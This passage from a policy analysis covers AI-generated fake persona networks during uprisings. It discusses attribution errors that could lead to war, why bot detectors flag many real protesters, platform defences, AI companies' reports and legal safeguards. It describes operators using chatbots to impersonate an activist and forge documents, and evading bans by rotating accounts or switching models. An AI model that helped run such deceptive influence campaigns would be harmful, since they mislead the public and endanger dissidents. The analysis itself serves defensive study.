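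Because leaders have so many alternatives, war should appeal mainly to those who can't repress or satisfy their opponents, expect to lose office, and have a foreign dispute that their public cares about. Few leaders meet all of these conditions.

### How a fake uprising could lead to war

A hidden AI campaign could cause a war even if no leader wanted a distraction. This could happen in at least four ways, all with some precedent, but no known war has begun because of fake accounts.

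| Route to war | Nearest precedent | Did war follow? |
|---|---|---|
| A government blames the wrong state | The explosion of the USS *Maine*, 1898 | Yes, though there were other causes |
| A third party frames a rival | The cyberattack on the Winter Olympics, 2018 | No |
| A government retaliates for a real operation | The American response to Russian interference in 2016 | No |
| An outside power attacks because unrest makes a regime look weak | Iraq's invasion of Iran, 1980 | Yes |

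During an uprising, a government wants to know within hours who is responsible, and it may blame the wrong party. The American battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbour in February 1898, killing more than 260 people. A naval inquiry blamed a mine, American newspapers blamed Spain, and the two countries were at war by the end of April. A 1976 study led by Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that a coal fire inside the ship had probably caused the explosion. The United States had other reasons to fight, including Spain's brutal war against Cuban rebels, so a correct finding might not have prevented the war.

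A case from February 1998 is closer in method, and it ended harmlessly. Hackers broke into American military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some officials suspected Iraq, but investigators traced the attacks to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had advised them.

AI personas leave similarly misleading clues. The Iranian and Israeli operators whom US officials described in 2026 used Chinese models, so an investigator who looked only at which model was used would have blamed China.

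How sure a government should be before it retaliates depends on the benefit of punishing the real culprit (B) and the harm of attacking an innocent state (H). If p is the probability that the attribution is right, retaliation is worthwhile on average only if pB > (1 − p)H, which means that p must exceed H/(B + H). If the harm is nine times the benefit, the government needs to be more than 90% sure. A government that retaliated ten times with 90% confidence would have a 65% chance of hitting at least one innocent country. A lower standard of proof may be reasonable for sanctions than for an air strike, because sanctions imposed by mistake can be lifted with an apology.

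A third party could also create the false clues on purpose. Russian military hackers disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea with software that contained traces pointing to North Korea. Security researchers exposed the deception, and the United States charged six Russian officers in 2020. Framing a rival with personas would take less technical skill, because the clues might be only phrases, working hours and favourite causes.

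Governments have staged attacks as a pretext for wars they already wanted. In 1931, Japanese officers blew up a section of railway in Manchuria, blamed Chinese soldiers and used the incident to seize the region. Tricking two other countries into fighting each other is much harder, and there seems to be no well-documented modern case of it. The victim would have to believe the clues, reject the accused state's denials and be willing to fight that state.

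Retaliation for a real operation has clearer precedents, but most were mild. After Russia's interference in the 2016 election, the United States expelled 35 Russian officials and imposed sanctions. It also reportedly cut off the Internet Research Agency's internet access during the 2018 midterm elections. Neither country used armed force. A ruler might react more strongly to fake personas calling for revolution, because the ruler's life could be at stake.

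States have gone to war over other kinds of covert operation. In June 1914, assassins armed with the help of Serbian military intelligence officers killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia a month later without establishing that the Serbian government had ordered the murder. But killing an heir is a much greater provocation than publishing fake posts, and many in Vienna already wanted a war with Serbia.

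The best historical precedents are attacks on countries weakened by unrest. Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, when Iran was still in turmoil after its revolution and had purged many of its officers. Somalia invaded Ethiopia in 1977, three years into a violent revolution there. Israel's defence minister said that Israel brought forward its attack on Iran after the protests of January 2026. Levy cites the historian Geoffrey Blainey's view that attacks exploiting another country's internal weakness have been more common than diversionary wars, but considers the question unresolved.

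Fake accounts could make this kind of attack more likely by exaggerating how weak a government is. A foreign leader who sees thousands of posts about mutinies and empty barracks may expect a quick victory. The operator's own government could make the same mistake if its analysts didn't know which accounts were fake. Intelligence agencies have better sources than social media, but they often have few of them in closed countries, and an internet shutdown makes those sources harder to check.

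An attacker who misjudges unrest in this way may also strengthen the government they hoped to topple. Saddam Hussein expected a short war when he invaded Iran in 1980. The fighting lasted almost eight years, and Ayatollah Khomeini's government used the invasion to consolidate its power.

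## How can fake networks be limited without silencing real protest?

Platforms can limit fake networks with fairly little harm to protesters if they target deceptive behaviour and the money behind it, and use reversible measures. The danger to protesters grows when people have to identify themselves, or when the government facing a protest decides which accounts are fake. Some mistakes are unavoidable because real protesters also act together.

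### How investigators find a network

Investigators look for patterns that would be unlikely among unconnected accounts, such as posting at the same moments, repeating the same text or pictures, sharing servers or registration details, or mostly following and promoting one another.

On 11 September 2025, for example, several news websites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes. The sites looked like independent local newsrooms. Anthropic found that someone in France had registered the domains of about 70 such sites within ten weeks, that the sites shared hosting, and that most of the X accounts promoting them were created in the same two months. It traced the network to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. Newspapers often print the same agency report at the same time, so the timing alone would have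 proved little.

AI personas weaken the evidence from timing and content most, because each can make the same complaint in different words and at a different time. Shared servers and payments are probably harder to disguise. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues want platforms to run detectors continuously and let outsiders audit them. The detectors would check whether accounts act independently, so nobody would have to rule on whether a political claim is true. But operators could train swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of genuine grassroots movements, and detectors will flag more real movements along with the fakes as the imitation improves.

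### Why a good detector flags so many real people

Suppose 10,000 accounts are posting about a protest and 500 of them are fake. A detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real users would flag 450 fakes and 475 real people (5% of 9,500). More than half of the 925 flagged accounts would be real, despite the low error rate, because real users outnumber fakes 19 to 1.

If b is the share of accounts that are fake, s the share of fakes that the detector catches, and e the share of real users it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged account is fake is

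sb / (sb + e(1 − b))

| Situation | Fakes flagged | Real users flagged | Chance that a flagged account is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| Only 100 of the 10,000 accounts are fake | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Varied personas halve the catch rate to 45% | 225 | 475 | 32% |
| The detector wrongly flags only 0.5% of real users | 450 | About 48 | 90% |

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few fakes. A platform could also require a second check. If its error rates were the same as the first check's and its mistakes were independent, 405 fakes and about 24 real people would fail both. But the mistakes would probably not be independent, because both checks would flag a real group that posts in bursts and shares slogans.

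Protesters are also likely to be wrongly flagged more often than other real users. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,500 real users are active protesters, and the detector wrongly flags 20% of them. If the total number of wrongly flagged users stays at 475, protesters make up 200 of them, or 42%, although they are only about 11% of real users.

The harm from a wrong flag depends on what happens to the flagged account. If a platform doesn't count the account's likes towards its trending list, a wrongly flagged person loses very little. Suspension can cut an organiser off from a march, and police who treat a list of flagged accounts as evidence could arrest 475 innocent people. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues suggest optional "AI shields", which would label suspicious posts and let readers choose whether to hide them. People running fake networks could abuse these too, by falsely reporting their opponents.

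### Five defences

| Defence | What it stops | What it misses | Whom it can harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger account security | Takeovers that use leaked passwords | Invented personas, and accounts that owners sell or lend | People who lose a device and can't get back in |
| Account-origin labels | Foreign personas that don't disguise their location | Domestic operators, and foreign ones who do disguise it | Exiles, and critics inside a repressive country |
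| Proof that a user is human | One operator running thousands of accounts | Hijacked, rented or fraudulently issued identities | People without documents, and anonymous dissidents |
| Limits on paid engagement | Hired likes, views and followers | Networks that a state runs itself | Groups that a platform wrongly accuses of buying support |
| AI Influence Observatory | Rushed or false attribution | Fast-moving events, and data that platforms withhold | People whom a mistaken report names |

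Account security has the fewest drawbacks. The hijackers on Bluesky probably used leaked login details. Passkeys would have blocked that method because they replace the password with a cryptographic key on the owner's devices, so there is no password to leak.

Origin labels are riskier. In November 2025 X began showing the country where each account appeared to be based, and users soon noticed that some popular accounts posing as patriotic Americans seemed to be run from abroad. Labels can expose a false identity without removing posts. But a label can be wrong if the user has a VPN, which routes traffic through another country, and an Iranian exile with every right to comment on Iran will look foreign.

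Most Iranians need a VPN to reach X, so a label placing an official or a journalist inside Iran also suggested that the person had the privilege of unfiltered internet access. For an anonymous critic, such a label could be dangerous because the police could use it to learn that the critic is in the country. X lets users show a region instead of a country, which reduces the danger but also makes the label less useful.

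Limits on paid engagement target the companies that sell fake popularity. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul company, sold access to a platform that managed about 1,000 fake X accounts and was aimed mainly at Malaysian voters. Anthropic saw a request for one million artificial views on the Malaysian prime minister's account, but doesn't say who wanted them. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues propose that platforms discount artificial engagement when they rank posts, pay nothing for it and publish audited figures on bot traffic. They want the rules to cover political parties and officeholders too. Platforms have a reason to resist, since fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue.

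In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission banned the trade in fake followers and views, but only where the buyer misrepresents their influence for a commercial purpose. The ban therefore leaves a gap for purely political uses.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues also suggest a symbolic subscription fee. At $1 a year, 10,000 personas would cost $10,000, which might deter a spammer but not an intelligence agency. A payment can also reveal a dissident's name.

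The AI Influence Observatory would be a network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international bodies. It would set common standards of evidence and give vetted researchers limited data in a form that protects users' privacy. After a serious cross-border incident, an impartial body would investigate and publish a report that regulators could use to justify sanctions. This could make governments less likely to punish the wrong country.

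It would struggle to keep up with an uprising, though. The investigation of PRISONBREAK appeared more than three months after the bombing of Evin Prison, and X had not answered the researchers' request for help. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues also warn that online fact-checks may not reach people who hear a rumour on the radio or in conversation.

### People who need anonymity

To an outsider, someone who criticises a violent government under an invented name looks much like a fake persona. Both may hide their faces, use a VPN and avoid personal details. Many of the PRISONBREAK personas hid their faces, as do many real Iranians who could go to prison for their posts.

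Requiring real names would protect readers from some fake personas but harm these people. In 2007, South Korea began requiring large websites to verify commenters' identities. In 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of two popular services. The country's Constitutional Court struck the law down the following year, finding no clear evidence that it had reduced illegal posts.

Cryptography offers a less intrusive way to show that a user is human. In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues describe a system in which an issuer, such as a post office, checks once that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. The person's phone can then create a different pseudonym for each website and prove that its owner holds a valid credential without revealing which one. A website could limit each person to one account but couldn't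 learn the person's name, even by comparing records with the issuer.

An operator who wanted 10,000 personas on such a website would need 10,000 credentials. Some people would sell or rent theirs, and malware could steal others. Millions of people have no identity documents, and checking faces or irises instead creates new risks to privacy. The choice of issuer is an even harder problem in a repressive country. A government that issues the credentials can refuse them to its opponents and make as many as it likes for people who don't exist. A website could accept several independent issuers, including some abroad, but then one person could obtain several credentials.

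Schroeder, Cha and colleagues accept that proof of humanity is "no panacea" and that real-identity rules can endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. They favour accounts that are verified but anonymous, with repeated checks to catch hijackers. If verification is optional, people who can't safely use it can still speak, though readers may take them less seriously.

Governments are already using AI to find their critics. According to Anthropic, an Iranian unit used Claude to analyse hundreds of thousands of social media posts and chose 39 opposition accounts to monitor. A commercial system, probably built for customers in the Gulf, sorted Iranians abroad into supporters and opponents of their government. Finding covert networks and finding groups of dissidents both involve grouping accounts by their posts and connections, so a data-sharing scheme meant to expose covert networks could also help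 governments find dissidents.

Dissidents also need ways to check one another's identity. Anthropic linked one operation to the People's Mojahedin Organisation of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators had Claude copy an activist's writing style from about 8,400 Telegram posts and then hold political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently didn't know Claude was writing. The operators also compiled profiles of people inside Iran, some with arrest histories. If Iranian security services had obtained those files, an operation meant to weaken the government could have led to arrests.

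### What AI companies have found

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers one Russian and one Iranian operation. The Russian operators appear to have controlled the Social Research Center, a research organisation in Latin America, through a persona called Mia Clark. The center's local employees apparently believed they were doing honest research. The operators also used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio clips, as Antoniuk (2026) describes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

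In one clip that appeared during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and shut off the water to La Paz. The government denied this, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*. This is a rare documented attempt to use AI to inflame a protest already under way. The denial shows that officials took the rumour seriously, but it doesn't show that the rumour brought anyone onto the streets.

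The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers, but the operation's own social media comments attracted little attention.

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, category 1 means an operation stayed within one community or platform, while category 6 means it triggered a policy response or other concrete action, such as violence. Anthropic's September 2026 report rates eight of the nine operations it covers.

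| Category | Operations in the two reports |
|---|---|
| 1 | Posts praising a Kenyan minister |
| 2 | The French agency's news sites, the Malaysian election platform, and the Iranian exile network |
| 3 | Iranian state propaganda institutions, fabricated news in Bangladesh, and a campaign directed from the United Arab Emirates |
| 4 | A Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic, and the invented journalists from Iran |
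| 5 | The Russian operation in Latin America |
| 6 | None |

The operations that spread furthest used radio, established news outlets and real staff. Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement, though the company sometimes intervened before an operation could build an audience. The scale measures how far material spread, so an operation in category 5 may still have persuaded very few people.

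Banning an operator's accounts doesn't necessarily stop the operation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. The ban took away a convenient tool, but they still had their research centre. Publicity may have hurt them more, since the centre's employees could now learn whom they worked for.

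Operators can also open new accounts or switch to another company's model. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce false news. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that returned after the company exposed it a year earlier, and that also made videos with other companies' tools. Evasion is harder when companies cooperate. Anthropic found the Kenyan campaign after OpenAI shared a tip about operators who had returned to OpenAI's platform.

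AI companies can't ban people from using an open-weight model they have downloaded, so the companies' reports are also a biased sample. They may leave out some of the most automated campaigns, including the agent-run ones that US officials described in 2026. But the posts still have to appear on a platform, whichever model wrote them, so platforms have a chance to find campaigns that AI companies can't see.

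### What governments require of platforms

The European Union has the most developed rules. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) explains that the Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess the risk of coordinated manipulation every year and give vetted researchers access to data. The Act does not require users to give their real names.

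Enforcement has been slow. The European Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million, against X on 5 December 2025. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, reports that the Commission found X's blue checkmark deceived users and exposed them to impersonation. Anyone could pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who they were, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X’s €120 million fine a first under DSA* (2025). The Commission also found that X's advertising archive was inadequate and that X failed to give researchers access to public data. It gave X three months to comply.

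On 3 December 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. One of its complaints is that Meta didn't introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post such advertisements in bulk (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can still respond, and the Commission could fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover in a final decision.

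Better verification and detection would also help against political personas, but neither case is about them. An investigation of TikTok, opened in December 2024, is more relevant because it covers election risks. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* lists the election part as still open more than a year later. Meanwhile, in November 2026, EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reported Russian interference aimed at Spain's elections on 29 November.

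The United States has no comparable law. The Justice Department brings individual cases under sanctions, money-laundering and foreign-agent laws. Some states, including California, require operators to disclose certain bots, but an operator hiding abroad is unlikely to comply. According to The Regulatory Review, the Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws, including those on bots. The Constitution also strongly protects anonymous political speech, so Congress would struggle to require everyone to identify themselves.

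The federal government has also closed or shrunk the units that tracked foreign influence. The State Department's Global Engagement Center shut in December 2024 after Congress did not renew its mandate, and the department closed its successor in April 2025. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. The cybersecurity agency CISA put staff who worked on election disinformation on leave that month. In August, the Director of National Intelligence announced cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center.

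Officials defended some of these decisions as protecting free speech. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the State Department office had worked to silence Americans, a charge its defenders reject. Stricter limits on the units' contact with platforms would have addressed that concern while preserving their intelligence work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and university researchers still publish investigations, but they can't intercept foreign communications or expel diplomats.

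### The rule against fomenting revolt abroad

International law already forbids some of what a foreign operator might attempt. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared that no state may "organize, assist, foment, finance, incite or tolerate" subversive activities aimed at the violent overthrow of another state's government. A 1936 treaty bans radio broadcasts that incite people in another country to acts incompatible with its internal order, though the United States, Nazi Germany and Fascist Italy never joined it.

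The International Court of Justice set out the main legal test in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States for supporting armed rebels. Intervention is unlawful if it coerces a state on matters that each state may decide freely, such as its political system. Training and arming rebels clearly met that test, but lawyers disagree about whether fake accounts do. Some argue that propaganda, even dishonest propaganda, leaves people free to ignore it. Others reply that a large enough deception stops a population from choosing for itself. Personas that call for a violent uprising are easier to condemn than personas that criticise a fuel tax, because the 1970 declaration specifically covers incitement to violent overthrow.

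A victim must also show that a state directed the operation or controlled the people who ran it. Citizen Lab thought Israel was the most likely sponsor of PRISONBREAK but could not prove it. State involvement is even harder to prove when private contractors run the operation.

Even a state that wins in court may be unable to enforce the judgment. The United States rejected the 1986 ruling against it and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. Powerful governments sometimes make their appeals openly, as when Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu urged Iranians to overthrow their government.

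The rule also protects governments rather than protesters. A repressive government can cite it against foreign broadcasters or human rights groups that help citizens publish evidence of killings. Separate human rights treaties protect free expression and peaceful assembly, including for people who agree with a foreign state.

### Who decides that an account is a foreign bot?

Supporters of stronger powers argue that fake crowds also harm genuine protesters by making people doubt real crowds. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues add that AI swarms could harass journalists and dissidents until they withdraw from public life, and that platforms won't act firmly enough while fake engagement earns them money.

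Opponents point out that a government with the power to remove foreign bots could also use it against critics by declaring them foreign. In December 2011 Russia's security service asked the social network VK to block groups that were organising protests, and VK's founder, Pavel Durov, refused. A law that let the service call those groups foreign-controlled would have made refusal much harder. Singapore passed such a law in 2021. It lets the home affairs minister order platforms to block accounts suspected of taking part in a foreign campaign. Appeals go to a special tribunal, and the ordinary courts have only a limited role. In 2024 the government used the law against 95 accounts that it linked to the exiled Chinese businessman Guo Wengui. Those accounts may well have been a coordinated network, but the same procedure would apply to accounts that were not part of one.

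In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, who had come first. The services counted about 25,000 accounts in the campaign, but more than two million people had voted for him. Journalists later reported that a party in the governing coalition had paid for some of the posts that ended up helping Georgescu. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul an election based on classified intelligence alone.

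Schroeder, Cha and colleagues want mandatory detection, but acknowledge that governments could use badly designed mandates to punish platforms selectively. They propose outside audits, prompt disclosure when a platform flags an account, and a way to correct false positives. They are most worried about official AI agents that reply to propaganda, since a government could use them against dissent. Those agents would need independent supervision, public criteria for what counts as manipulation, and clear labels on everything they post.

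Civil liberties groups put more weight on account holders' rights. In 2018, some of these groups and a number of academics published the first version of the Santa Clara Principles, which ask platforms to tell users why they removed a post or account, let users appeal to a human reviewer, and publish figures on removals. A later version also asks platforms to disclose government demands. Many of these groups oppose compulsory identification and want a court to approve any official order to remove political speech.

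The two sets of safeguards are mostly compatible, except on whether a government should be able to order a removal at all. A government facing protests has the strongest motive to misuse that power, so it should at least have to persuade an independent court, with evidence the account holder can challenge. Without a court order, it can still publish what it knows and send it to the platform.

Appeals also have to be decided quickly to be useful during an uprising. If checking each of the 925 flagged accounts takes 20 minutes, ten reviewers would need nearly four working days, while Nepal's prime minister resigned on the second day of protests.
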